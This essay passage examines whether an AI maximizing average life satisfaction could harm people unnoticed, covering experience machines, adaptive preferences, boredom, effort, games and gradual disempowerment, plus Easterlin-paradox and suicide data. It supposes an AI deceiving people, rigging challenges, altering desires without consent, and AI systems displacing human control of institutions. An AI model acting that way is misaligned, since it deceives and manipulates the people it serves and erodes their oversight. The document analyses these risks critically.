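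Some people also refuse for reasons that Nozick ruled out. About a third of the students who rejected his machine ignored the terms of the story, for example by worrying that it would break down, and the encyclopedia reports that Weijers classed another tenth as overreacting to it. Discarding all of those answers but keeping every answer in favour of the machine leaves roughly 37 students for reality and 13 for the machine. Philosophers don't seem to follow the rules any better. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, such failures of imagination affected 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople.

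Rowland objects that Weijers's version of Boris makes people choose between reality and a great deal of pleasure. Someone could believe that both are good for people and that this much pleasure outweighs reality. De Brigard's results fit that belief, since far more people would leave the machine for Monaco than for prison. When Rowland made the lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose reality. The survey did not offer "it makes no difference" as an answer, a severe flaw according to the encyclopedia. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 said in their explanation that they were indifferent, and that indifferent people should have split about evenly.

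A second objection is stronger. If the two lives are equally happy, choosing reality means giving up no happiness, so anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that reality matters should choose it. Rowland's result therefore shows that nearly everyone gives reality some weight, but not how much. If people lose contact with reality and their satisfaction stays level, some weight is enough to make the loss a harm. If their satisfaction rises, the answer depends on how much weight reality gets, and in that case people are roughly evenly divided.

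Much of the reality that people value may be other people. In Weijers's later survey, support for the machine rose from 42% to 68% when family and friends had already gone. This doesn't support the view that only experience matters. The machine offered improved versions of the same people, and respondents were told to ignore how their choice would affect others. Anyone who stayed out because of their family therefore preferred their actual family to the experience of having one.

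The surveys contain much less evidence about agency. In 2011, Weijers told students that people in the machine really made autonomous decisions, and 75 of 124 (60%) chose the machine for Boris. In the 2012 story, people in the machine only felt as if they did, and 54.5% chose it. A gap of six points between two groups of this size could easily be due to chance.

People also disagree about less fantastic cases. The economist Arrieta Zefferino, in *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, had people choose for others whose beliefs differed from the truth. Of the participants, 42% treated welfare as independent of what the person believed, 22% as depending only on beliefs, and 29% as depending on both. About seven in ten therefore thought that a fact could matter to someone who would never learn of it.

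### What people give up happiness for

People also face trade-offs between happiness and other things in ordinary life. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) described pairs of options to survey respondents and asked which one they would choose and which would give them higher subjective well-being. In one scenario, one job pays $80,000 a year and allows about 7.5 hours of sleep a night, while the other pays $140,000 but has unusual hours and leaves less time for sleep.

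The two answers usually matched, which is the source of the 80% figure that Prati and Senik cite. In the remaining cases, people said they would choose the option they expected to make them less happy, and these exceptions were systematic. Benjamin and colleagues found that an expected sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status all helped explain choices beyond what expected well-being explained.

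The result for control is the most relevant to the 9.8 society. It suggests that some people would accept a lower rating of their lives to keep more control over them, so an AI that maximized the rating would sometimes give them lives they would not choose. The choices were hypothetical, though, and a choice can aim at something other than one's own good, as when a parent gives up happiness for a child. A hedonist would add that people who sacrifice happiness for status are probably making a mistake, and could say the same of people who sacrifice it for control.

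### Wanting only what one can have

The case of the woman with the AI assistant is closer to an adaptive preference than to the experience machine. The experience machine depends on deception, but she may not be deceived about anything. She knows what the assistant does and no longer wants to do it herself.

The term comes from the philosopher Jon Elster, whose *Sour Grapes* (1983) begins with the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If welfare consists of getting what one wants, keeping the fox away from the grapes does not reduce his welfare, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. Elster objects that the fox's preferences cannot justify keeping him away, since the exclusion produced them.

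Elster doesn't condemn every adjustment to circumstances. A Stoic or a Buddhist may deliberately learn to want less, which Elster calls character planning. An adaptive preference forms without the person's awareness, usually by making the unavailable option look worse than it did. Elster also distinguishes adaptive preferences from learned ones. If someone tries both city and country life and comes to prefer the country, that preference should last. The fox's preference would probably reverse if the grapes came within reach. Elster draws a partial test from this. If a person wants to do something, and knows that they are free to do it and free not to, then necessity has not shaped the want.

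In *On Ethics and Economics* (1987), the economist Amartya Sen argues that people in lasting poverty or subjection, such as a destitute beggar, a landless labourer or a dominated wife, may learn to take pleasure in small things because constant grief would make life unbearable. A measure based on pleasure or desire would then record only a small loss. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he cites a health survey from Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, whose position was generally worse. The figures for indifferent health alone, a vaguer category that depends more on a person's own standards, were 45.6% and zero.

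Martha Nussbaum developed the idea in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She describes women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this and didn't think of themselves as malnourished, because they knew no other way of living. Afterwards they pressed local officials for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. A satisfaction survey might well have recorded the programme as a harm, because it made the women less content before it brought them any water.

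Unlike the fox, who had once wanted the grapes, many of these women had never formed the wish, so there was no earlier preference to restore. Nussbaum also points out that some adaptation is healthy. Children who want to fly like birds give up the idea and are probably better off for it, and she herself once wanted to be a great opera singer. She concludes that people need some account of what matters in a life to tell healthy adaptation from harmful adaptation. Hers is a list of ten central capabilities, things that everyone should be able to do or be. They include bodily health, control over one's environment and practical reason, which is the ability to reflect critically and plan one's own life.

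Adaptive preferences are a problem for both satisfaction and desire measures because both compare what a person has with a standard the person sets. If deprivation lowers that standard, both measures can rise while the person's circumstances stay the same or get worse. Counting only informed desires, the approach that *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* supports, would probably handle the case of the women in Andhra Pradesh, who wanted clean water once they knew they could get it. It may not help with someone who learns all about independence and still doesn't want it.

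### The case for trusting contented people

Hedonists reply that an event harms nobody if it never changes anyone's experience. Suppose that a colleague insults a man behind his back, and it never affects how he feels or how anyone treats him. His life is never any worse from his point of view. On the hedonist view, the colleague may have behaved badly without reducing the man's welfare. Weijers reports that when he asks people whether an event can affect someone's life without affecting their experience, they often answer confidently, then give the opposite answer about an insult of this kind.

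The distinction between morality and welfare also gives hedonists an answer to a newer version of Nozick's argument. The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagines a businessman who dies happy, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when in fact they have all deceived him for their own gain. Most people think his life went worse than one that felt the same but in which the love was real. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer discuss a similar comparison, between a real life and a life in the machine, and suggest that moral judgements are distorting people's answers. A real life does some good in the world, unlike a simulated one, so people may be right to admire it more but wrong to infer that it is better for the person who lives it.

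Sen's examples look weaker against hedonism than against satisfaction surveys. His beggar is hungry and his labourer is exhausted, and hunger and exhaustion feel bad whether or not anyone complains. A hedonist can say that the survey in Singur missed the widows' suffering and that a better measure of their feelings would have found it. To refute hedonism, one would need an example of someone who is deprived but whose days really are pleasant, and in that case it is much less obvious that anything is wrong.

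Hedonists and their allies also ask who is entitled to call such a person deprived. The charge of adaptive preference is hard to answer because the accused can only cite preferences that the critic already distrusts. People in power have often claimed to know what contented people needed better than those people did. Elizabeth Barnes (2009) shows how easily this happens with disability. Many disabled people say they value their lives as they are, and others dismiss this as adjustment to misfortune, usually without independent evidence. An AI that used the same reasoning to protect people's agency could instead undermine it by overruling anyone who disagreed with it about how to live.

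Nussbaum answers that governments should secure capabilities and leave people free not to use them. A person with plenty of food may choose to fast, which is different from starving. Likewise, the woman could go on delegating every decision as long as she remained able to take them back. This removes much of the paternalism, since nobody forces her to live differently, though someone still has to decide which abilities belong on the list. On this view, the loss of skill is more serious than the delegation, because after ten years without making a serious decision she may no longer be able to manage her own life, even though she is legally free to.

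### Satisfaction that is informed and autonomous

The philosopher L. W. Sumner takes a middle position in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996). He argues that well-being is authentic happiness, meaning informed and autonomous satisfaction with one's life. In his view, nothing on a list of goods adds to the well-being of someone who doesn't care about it. But he also holds that satisfaction doesn't settle how well a person's life is going if it rests on ignorance or manipulation.

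The requirement to be informed covers only facts that would make a difference to the person. Sumner gives the example of a woman who has been happy for years with a partner she wrongly believes to be faithful. Her ignorance matters only if the truth would change how she judges those years, in which case her happiness was not fully informed. The autonomy requirement concerns the standards by which people judge their lives. Indoctrination and oppressive upbringing can give people standards that are not their own, and this is how Sumner deals with Sen's cases. He still treats people's reports as authoritative unless there is reason to doubt them, so the burden of proof is on the critic.

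Autonomy is harder to define. Everyone gets their values partly from parents, teachers and friends, and no formula separates ordinary upbringing from manipulation. A person can at least compare their standards with those of people raised differently. If an AI system educated, advised and entertained everyone from childhood, there might be nobody left to compare with. A satisfaction survey in that society could accurately record how people judge their lives and still provide very little evidence of authentic happiness.

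### What an optimizer would be free to take away

Suppose the woman has lost the ability to run her own life, but her days are as pleasant as ever. Whether she has been harmed can depend on why she doesn't mind. She may want to direct her life and falsely believe that she does. She may have grown up with the assistant and never learned to want anything else. Or she may have managed on her own for years, disliked it, and freely handed over the work, fully understanding what she would lose.

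| Theory of well-being | Falsely believes she is in charge | Never learned to want it | Tried it and gave it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | No harm | No harm | No harm |
| Satisfaction, taken at face value | No harm | No harm | No harm |
| Actual desires | Harm | No harm | No harm |
| Informed desires | Harm | Harm if information would create the wish | No harm |
| Sumner's authentic happiness | Harm if the truth would change her judgement | Her satisfaction doesn't settle it | No harm |
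| Objective list that includes autonomy | Harm | Harm | Harm, perhaps outweighed |

For an AI with a hedonist objective, none of these cases involves a loss. It would have reason to preserve people's agency only as long as agency made them feel better, and it would have reason to build experience machines if they worked. An AI that served people's actual desires could not satisfy a woman who wanted to be in charge by deceiving her, but it could try to change what she wanted. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* considers a pill, based on a thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Arneson, that replaces someone's desires with ones that leave them better satisfied. In Arneson's version, the new desires include desires for mindless work and watching television. The essay observes that if subjective well-being is all that matters and more of it is always better,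 taking the pill is best for that person. On Sumner's account, this conclusion would not hold if the AI gave people the pill without their consent, because the new standards would not be their own.

A designer cannot be certain which theory is correct. The weakness in Rowland's survey is that respondents could choose reality without losing any happiness, so even a small chance that reality matters gave them a reason to choose it. Similarly, a designer with any doubt about hedonism has a reason to let people keep some of their agency if doing so makes them no less satisfied. If keeping agency does make people less satisfied, the designer has to decide how much satisfaction it is worth. Weijers's students divided almost evenly over a similar choice faced by Boris.

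## Arguments that a world without problems would lack challenge, purpose and control

An AI that kept average life satisfaction at 9.8 would have solved most of the problems that now keep people busy. Some writers think people would lose something important along with the problems. *Fun Theory*, an overview on the discussion site LessWrong, recounts George Orwell's complaint that Christian authors could never describe a heaven in which an ordinary person would actively want to live. More recent authors predict that life would run out of novelty, that effort would stop mattering, or that people would no longer control their own lives and institutions. A satisfaction survey should detect such a loss if it makes people miserable, but several of these losses might not, and the survey could miss them.

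### Novelty for its own sake

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, published a series of essays on this subject in 2008 and 2009. *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) lists boredom, sympathy and consciousness as human qualities so important that losing any one of them would destroy most of the value of the future. By boredom he means a preference for a steady supply of novelty, and he counts an activity as novel if it teaches people something they didn't already know. He exempts very basic processes, such as breathing, and very general ones, such as thinking, but considers repeating anything in between a waste. In his view, someone who played a single level of a video game forever would be wasting their life, even if the pixels were a slightly different colour each time.

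Boredom may have evolved because it made our ancestors explore. But Yudkowsky argues that people now want novelty for its own sake, much as they want sex even when they use birth control. A machine with a simple objective would instead look for better options only while the likely benefit outweighed the effort of searching, and then repeat the best one it had found.

Suppose an AI plans a man's evenings and tries to maximize the total of his ratings over the next 10,000 of them, or about 27 years. He rated his best evening so far 9.7. An untried evening would get a 7 on average, with a one in a thousand chance of a 9.9, which the AI could then repeat. Trying something new lowers tonight's expected rating by about 2.7 points. The expected gain over the later evenings is 0.001 × 0.2 × 10,000, or 2 points, which is less than the loss, so the AI repeats his best evening all 10,000 times.

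This calculation assumes that he never tires of it. Real people do, so his ratings would fall and the AI would have to provide some variety. But variety would count only for its effect on the ratings. A drug that stopped him from tiring of the same evening would work as well and might take fewer resources.

One objection is that every intelligent agent has to explore, so any successful optimizer would develop something like boredom. Yudkowsky replies that boredom is only one way to make an agent explore, and that an ideal optimizer would explore less and less as the likely improvements shrank. The AI in the example had stopped exploring altogether. Another objection is that many people seem happy to succeed in the same way year after year. That may be true of their careers, but they probably don't eat the same dinner or watch the same film every night.

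A harder objection to answer is that a society with this much technology could edit boredom out of people, so that repetition would bother nobody. Yudkowsky thinks a mind could reasonably edit itself so that its own basic workings never bore it. But he doesn't want to become a more passive creature, however happy, and he holds that people can care about what they are as well as how they feel. This is a good reason not to edit anyone who agrees with him. It doesn't apply to children whom an AI designs never to feel bored, since they would never share his wish. Their lives would be worse for them only if novelty belongs on an objective list of goods. A critic could still say that a world of such people is less valuable than ours, but that wouldn't mean anyone in it had been harmed.

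A satisfaction survey would probably pick up boredom that people feel, since someone who is bored most of the day is unlikely to rate their life a 10. An AI maximizing the rating would try to reduce that boredom. If it used the drug, the ratings would recover. A diary of what the man did each evening would show that his evenings had stopped changing, which questions about his feelings would not reveal.

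### Whether a long life runs out of interest

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that an endless life would unavoidably become boring. *The Makropulos Case* (1973) takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, a woman who has stayed 42 for 300 years by taking an elixir. She has become cold and indifferent to everything, so she refuses another dose and dies.

Williams argues that people have reason to go on living because of what he calls categorical desires, such as the desire to finish a book or see a child grow up. These differ from desires that matter only if one is going to be alive anyway, like wanting a painless old age. He thinks an endless life would be worth wanting only if the person living it were still oneself and the life suited one's present aims. Someone whose character stays the same will eventually have had every experience that could interest them,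 and will then be bored. If their character keeps changing, they may avoid boredom, but their later aims will mean little to them today, when they are deciding whether to live forever.

Williams also has a reply to the drug example. He thinks boredom is something like a perception of how little one's surroundings have to offer. If it were just an unpleasant side effect of a long life, he writes, we could imagine it away along with life's other discomforts. If Williams is right, the drug would leave the man's evenings as empty as before and make him unable to notice.

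John Martin Fischer replied in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) that Williams overlooks repeatable pleasures. Some pleasures exhaust themselves, so a person who climbs a mountain to prove that they can may not want to climb it again. But good meals, sex, music and prayer can satisfy people again after a suitable interval. Fischer also thinks Williams asks too much of an endless life, because no single activity has to stay absorbing forever if a person can move among many, and a good life can contain some boredom.

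Whether Fischer is right depends partly on how fully these pleasures recover. If each took six months to recover completely, a person with about 180 of them could enjoy a fresh one every day indefinitely. If each regained only 99% of its previous strength every six months, it would lose almost two-thirds of its strength in 50 years. Nobody has lived long enough to test this over centuries. Williams could also object that a good dinner makes life pleasant without giving anyone a reason to prolong it. But people look forward to next summer or the next concert, and it's not clear why that shouldn't count as a reason.

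The same worry can arise within a normal lifespan if an AI completes people's projects for them. Someone whose AI finishes their book, wins their political campaign and raises their child might run out of categorical desires at 40. If this person ended up like Elina Makropulos, they would surely rate their life close to 0, and a survey would show it.

### Effort and the outcome

In his 2008 essay *High Challenge*, Yudkowsky imagines one programmer making a computer game more difficult while another writes software that plays the difficult parts for the player. He argues that if the point of playing were to collect gold and experience points, the best game would be the easiest one, and players would end up looking forever at a screen that said "YOU WIN". He concludes that some goals are valuable because of what pursuing them involves. A race, for example, is worth running only if the other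 racers are real and the runner could lose.

Yudkowsky doesn't apply this to everything. If someone has worked on a cure for cancer for 20 years and an alien offers one for thirty dollars, they should take it, because the patients' suffering matters far more than the researcher's fulfilment. A near-optimal world would have few problems as serious as cancer, so people would have less reason to give up challenge for results. Its AI could supply challenges if people missed them. But if its objective were satisfaction, it could supply rigged races as long as the runners didn't know, and they would answer a survey question about accomplishment the same way as after fair races.

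Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* (2009) describes two dangers of having a helper much more intelligent than oneself. People who believe help will always arrive may stop trying, as some children with hundred-million-dollar trust funds do. The help can also be so thorough that the outcome no longer depends on what they do.

His example of the second danger concerns an AI whose goal is for someone to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will earn $999,750, gives her $250 and leaves. She seems to have made 99.975% of the money herself, but if the AI had predicted that she would do nothing, it would have given her the whole million. Whether her work made any difference depends on the AI's policy, as a comparison with two simpler policies shows.

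| The AI's policy | Total if she earns $999,750 | Total if she earns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Always give her $250 | $1,000,000 | $250 |
| Predict her earnings and make up the difference to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Always give her $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 |

The AI that always gives her a million is the most generous, and yet every dollar she earns still adds a dollar to her total. If the AI makes up the difference, her work adds nothing. (A state benefit that shrinks by a dollar for every dollar a person earns has a similar effect.)

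With either of the first two policies, a woman who works receives the same gift and earns the same amount. Unless someone told her which policy the AI followed, she would answer every survey question the same way. To detect the difference, someone would have to examine the policy or see what happened to similar people who worked less. Agency, in the sense of making choices that affect what happens, therefore can't be inferred from a person's experience, or even from a complete record of what happened to them.

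Yudkowsky rejects the idea that an AI should preserve people's motivation by pretending that it won't help, because people can want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do. He suggests that the AI could improve the rules of the world and then let people use them. His model is the legal principle that courts follow precedent, which makes the law predictable enough for people to plan around. This might not work if the improved rules were so complicated that only an AI could understand them. He admits that modern law already fails by this standard, because nobody can know all of it.

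Stable rules would also conflict with maximizing satisfaction, because an AI with that goal would have reason to make an exception whenever doing so raised someone's rating. Human helpers leave plenty undone because they can't foresee or control very much. Yudkowsky calls this slack, and it allows people to shape their own futures. An optimizer that has almost reached its maximum may have removed most of it.

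### Games and artificial purposes

The philosopher Bernard Suits argued in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that games are what would be left to do in a utopia where nobody needed to do anything. He defined playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer wants to get a ball into a hole but accepts rules against carrying it there, because those rules make golf possible.

In Suits's utopia, machines produce any material good on command, nobody has psychological problems, and scientists have discovered everything there is to discover. A man who wants to build houses can still build them, although he could have them instantly by asking. A woman who loves research can work out the answer for herself instead of looking it up. Both have turned useful work into a game, and Suits held that a life of such games could be the ideal of human existence.

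Suits was less sure that people would accept it. Towards the end of the book, the Grasshopper, who speaks for Suits's theory, foresees that some people will decide life isn't worth living if their work is only a game. They will then persuade themselves that the houses they build and the discoveries they make are needed. A satisfaction survey would detect their despair but not the self-deception that relieved it. An AI that maximized satisfaction might even encourage the self-deception by falsely telling builders that there was a housing shortage.

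In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Bostrom (2024) asks how much human effort could become redundant. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that earlier utopias mostly still had problems but handled them better. They shared scarce goods fairly and gave free healthcare to people who fell ill. Bostrom considers worlds in which those problems are gone. Under what he calls shallow redundancy, people would lose paid work but still have reasons to exercise, study and look after their homes.

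Deep redundancy would remove these reasons too. Tiny machines could keep people fit while they slept, and an AI could edit knowledge and skills directly into their brains. Bostrom calls a world "post-instrumental" if no practical purpose requires human effort. In a "plastic" world, people could also change their minds and bodies as they liked. They could then easily cure the feeling of boredom, but Bostrom treats whether life would still be interesting as a separate question.

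He proposes five sources of value that might survive. The simplest is pleasure. The pleasure could also come from experiences worth having, such as an enhanced mind's appreciation of nature or quantum physics. People could do things for their own sake instead of passively enjoying themselves. They could adopt artificial purposes, much as people now climb Mount Everest without needing to (an example from The Independent's account of the book). And they could remain bound together by love, custom and tradition. For example, a handmade gift that expresses a feeling would not mean the same thing if a machine had made it.

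The last of these may do the most to limit redundancy. If a girl wants her father to read to her, no machine can do it for him, however well it reads. His effort is then useful in the ordinary sense, because she wants it to come from him. An AI could end this by becoming the companion she preferred, and both father and daughter might be as satisfied as before.

Some people might not regret losing purpose. Bostrom briefly mentions that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to it, and if they are right, a purposeless life could be a good one. But his plastic world poses a more serious problem for anyone relying on ratings. If an AI can alter how people feel and what they want, pleasure alone may be enough to get a 10 from everyone. Average satisfaction would then not fall if the other four sources disappeared, so the AI would have no reason to preserve them.

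### Recipients of well-being

John Danaher, a legal philosopher in Ireland, thinks that losing work and losing purpose require different responses. In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019) argues that work is bad for most people most of the time and that society should automate it. But he warns that automating life more generally could block achievement, make the world harder to understand, capture people's attention, manipulate them and turn them into passive recipients of well-being.

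Danaher calls the threat to achievement the severance problem. To achieve something, a person has to help bring about a valuable result, and automation can sever the connection between the person and the result. If machines cure every disease and prove every theorem, people can enjoy the results but can't take credit for them, and a guaranteed income wouldn't change that. Danaher had already raised this concern in *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2017), where he set aside how to share the gains from automation and asked what people would do with their lives.

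People who have spent years developing a skill may feel this loss acutely. Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost 4–1 to the AI system AlphaGo in 2016, later said he could no longer enjoy the game. But chess is still popular decades after computers overtook the best players, which suggests many people don't need to be useful or unbeatable to value what they do. Those who learned chess after that never expected to be better than a computer. Satisfaction surveys might therefore register severance for a generation and then stop registering it as people with the older expectations died. It would be hard to tell from the surveys whether the problem had gone away or people had just stopped expecting to achieve anything.

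The agency problem concerns people's ability and willingness to act. Danaher, in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, contrasts moral agents, who can take responsibility for what they do, with moral patients, whose welfare matters but who don't set and pursue moral goals of their own. Adults are both. Danaher expects people to use their agency less when machines meet their needs, though he doesn't expect robots to deprive anyone of the status of an agent. He compares agency to a muscle that weakens without exercise. He illustrates this with the film *WALL-E*, in which friendly robots carry people around on motorized chairs and keep them supplied with food and entertainment.

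His first premise is that anything that suppresses moral agency threatens some of the basic values of modern civilization. His second is that current trends in robotics and AI are likely to suppress it. He supports the first by pointing out that ancient Greek ethics identifies the good life with developing traits such as courage and honesty, which people can hardly do if they never act. A hedonist could accept that automation threatens those values and still deny that it makes anyone worse off. The second premise is a prediction about behaviour, and the comparison with a muscle doesn't establish it. Trials in which people use AI systems can test it more directly.

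A satisfaction survey would be a poor way to detect the agency problem. Danaher defines a moral patient as someone on whom others bestow well-being, so a society of well-cared-for patients should score very highly. The woman who lets an AI assistant choose her job and friends is close to being such a patient. She may also have stopped asking whether her choices are good for anyone else, and a survey question about her satisfaction with her own life would not reveal that.

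Danaher himself is optimistic. In *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, he recommends withdrawing from work into a life of games, which he thinks would allow a valuable kind of flourishing. He takes the worry about isolation seriously, and begins with the roughly half a million young people in Japan who live as urban hermits. Games can preserve much of what the severance problem threatens, since a player's skill determines who wins. They do less for moral agency if nothing outside the game depends on what the players do.

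### Losing control of institutions

Societies can lose agency too, even if individuals still make plenty of choices in their own lives. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen without any AI seizing power or disobeying its instructions.

One argument that people would lose control starts from the reasons institutions serve them. Voting and consumer choice are among those reasons, but the argument rests more on institutions' need for human labour. Workers have received about 60% of US national income for over a century, which gives them money to spend, and companies compete for it. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs people to staff the police. If AI systems do this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments will be under pressure to use them, and will then depend less on people and have less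 reason to serve them. States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes are a milder precedent, because they can give their citizens less attention.

In the less extreme outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer but lose influence. Crime falls, public services improve and elections continue. But politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Citizens can no longer follow the decisions well enough to challenge them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever while their cultures remain marginal in the states around them.

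Average life satisfaction could easily rise during such a transition. Kulveit and colleagues accept that quality of life might never fall below today's level, and they describe the loss as one of human potential. People might on balance be no worse off, as in the two-good society whose resources doubled. The loss of influence is also so diffuse that even someone who values having a say might not rate their life any lower.

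In the more extreme outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. A survey would detect this, but by then people might have lost the economic and political power to respond. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want researchers to track influence itself, for example by measuring the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could see what was happening and stop it, because a remedy in one area can cause trouble in another. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it prevents poverty, but its citizens then depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes.

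Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this scenario implausible because it contains so little conflict. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that worsens the decline and ignore feedback that would slow it, such as organized resistance. He points out that people respond to what they think is happening. Customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Expectations about AI could similarly cause upheaval well before AI could replace everyone, so a smooth, unopposed decline is only one of many possibilities.

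He is probably right that the transition would be less orderly than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, although they do discuss protest and expect AI-run security forces to make it less effective. His objection is weaker for the 9.8 society. People who organize usually have a grievance, and an AI that dealt with each grievance as it arose would remove much of their reason to organize. Some would still resist on principle, since Benjamin and colleagues found that people will give up some expected happiness for more control over their lives. But they would first have to notice that they had lost control. A survey could ask people whether they were able to change a law they disliked, but only those who had recently tried would know.

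## Comparisons of satisfaction, suicide and meaning across countries

Those arguments concern future societies, but researchers have also studied whether income, satisfaction and suicide are correlated across existing countries, which differ widely in all three. If a country's average satisfaction rose while another sign of well-being got worse, the average would be an incomplete measure of how people were doing. But national averages are easy to misread, and researchers still dispute two of the best-known findings about them.

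### Economic growth and life satisfaction

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that the country had not become lastingly happier as it grew richer. *The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026) defines the modern version in two parts. At any one time, richer people and countries are happier than poorer ones. Over the long run, however, happiness does not rise significantly faster in countries whose incomes grow faster. Happiness here means how people evaluate their lives, usually their life satisfaction, and a country's income means its real GDP per person.

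To test the second part, a researcher fits a straight line to each country's survey averages to find how many points the country gains or loses per year, then checks whether countries with faster average economic growth tend to gain more points per year. The data should cover at least ten years, and preferably a whole business cycle. Suppose a country's average drops from 7 to 6.6 in a recession and takes five years to recover. A survey that began at the bottom would record a gain of 0.08 points a year during a period of growth, though people ended up no more satisfied than before the recession.

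Easterlin and O'Connor ran this test in 2022 on two sets of surveys covering up to 123 countries. By their largest estimate, an extra percentage point of annual growth would take about 100 years to raise average happiness by one point. In some countries, GDP and happiness moved in opposite directions. Nigeria's GDP, for example, more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, while its average life satisfaction fell.

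A gain of one point in a century is more than the link between income and life satisfaction among individuals would predict. In Economics Observatory's *Does getting richer make people happier?*, Ekaterina Oparina, Andrew Clark and Richard Layard estimate that people with twice the household income of others in their country rate their lives about 0.3 points higher. An extra percentage point of growth for 100 years multiplies income by 2.7, or about 1.4 doublings. If growth worked as well for a whole country as higher income seems to for a person, it would add only about 0.43 points in that century, so the hundred-year figure is weak evidence for the paradox. Easterlin and O'Connor's smaller estimates, and the uncertainty in all of the estimates, are better evidence.

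The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers argued in 2008 that satisfaction does rise with growth, however high incomes get. The sociologist Ruut Veenhoven has made a similar case since 1991. In *Economic Growth and Happiness in Nations Between 1946-2019*, Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven collected 118 series of survey averages, each covering at least 20 years, from 48 countries. They found a correlation of 0.28 between economic growth and the rise in happiness. An extra percentage point of growth went with an extra 0.0035 points of happiness per year, and they concluded that there is no paradox. They also state that ordinary growth of 2.2% a year would add a whole point in 25 years, but their estimate implies that this would take about 130.

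| Estimate | Points gained from an extra percentage point of growth for 100 years |
|---|---|
| What income differences between individuals would predict | 0.43 |
| Easterlin and O'Connor, largest estimate | About 1 |
| Easterlin and O'Connor, 67 countries together | 0.5 |
| Easterlin and O'Connor, allowing for 13 recovering economies | 0.1 |
| Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven | 0.35 |

Much of the dispute is about those 13 countries. Most are in eastern Europe, and their surveys began only after communism had collapsed, so the data cover the recovery but not the decline before it. O'Connor treats them separately for this reason. He adds that happiness did not recover faster in the ones that grew faster. Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven consider them a natural experiment that shows what growth can do. O'Connor seems right that a recovery isn't long-run growth, but setting aside countries where both income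 and happiness changed a great deal also makes a real link harder to find.

Veenhoven also argues from the fact that happiness rose in 67 of the 118 series and fell in only 25. O'Connor has a good answer to this. Nearly every economy grows over 20 years, so these numbers would look much the same if something other than growth had made people happier. Testing whether growth raises happiness requires comparing fast-growing countries with slow-growing ones. The correlation of 0.28 is based on that comparison, so O'Connor's answer doesn't refute it, but the correlation is less secure than 118 series would suggest because many of them come from the same countries.

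Economic growth may also matter more in poor countries. Oparina and colleagues found that between 2009 and 2019, growth was associated with rising well-being in low- and middle-income countries but not in rich ones, though they acknowledge that ten years is short for studying long-term trends. Easterlin and O'Connor found no significant long-run link between growth and well-being among 71 less developed countries.

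The paradox is a precedent for anyone who plans to maximize satisfaction, because governments have long treated GDP as a proxy for how well people are doing. If Easterlin was right, faster GDP growth does little for satisfaction in the long run, even though people in richer countries tend to be more satisfied. Easterlin explained this by saying that the countries of north-western Europe industrialized early because they had strong institutions and good education, and were also the first to adopt the employment policies and safety nets that make people happier. This would be a causal Goodhart effect, since the same institutions lay behind both the growth and the happiness.

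But GDP is the metric that fails here, and life satisfaction is the second measure that reveals the failure. The paradox does not prove that satisfaction misses harms, and some explanations of it suggest the opposite. Growth can bring congestion, pollution and weaker social ties. If these cancel out the benefits of higher income, satisfaction surveys have registered harms that GDP leaves out. Other explanations are that people compare themselves with neighbours who are also getting richer, adapt to what they have, or rescale their answers. If adaptation or rescaling can hide a gain, it can presumably hide a loss too.

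### Suicide in satisfied places

Suicide rates don't depend on survey answers, although officials misclassify some suicides. Suicides have very little direct effect on a country's average satisfaction score. In the United States, about 12.6 people in 100,000 died by suicide each year in the early 2010s. Even if all of them would have answered 0 and everyone else answered 10, their answers would have lowered the average by only about 0.001 points.

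In *Dark Contrasts*, Daly, Oswald and colleagues (2011) reported that suicide rates were higher in US states where people were more satisfied with their lives. They compared life satisfaction in a health survey of 1.3 million Americans with suicide rates in the 50 states and the District of Columbia. Utah ranked first in satisfaction and had the ninth-highest suicide rate, while New York ranked 45th and had the lowest suicide rate of any state.

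The correlation was 0.249, so differences in satisfaction accounted for about 6% of the variation in suicide rates. When Daly and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, race, education, income, marriage and employment, the correlation fell to 0.127 and was no longer statistically significant. They preferred the correlation between the states' rankings, because outliers such as Alaska affect it less, and this was 0.271, at the border of significance. The table of states in their working paper, *The Happiness—Suicide Paradox* (Daly, Oswald and colleagues, 2010), contains many exceptions to the pattern. After adjustment, Louisiana had the most satisfied people in the country but ranked only 40th for suicide.

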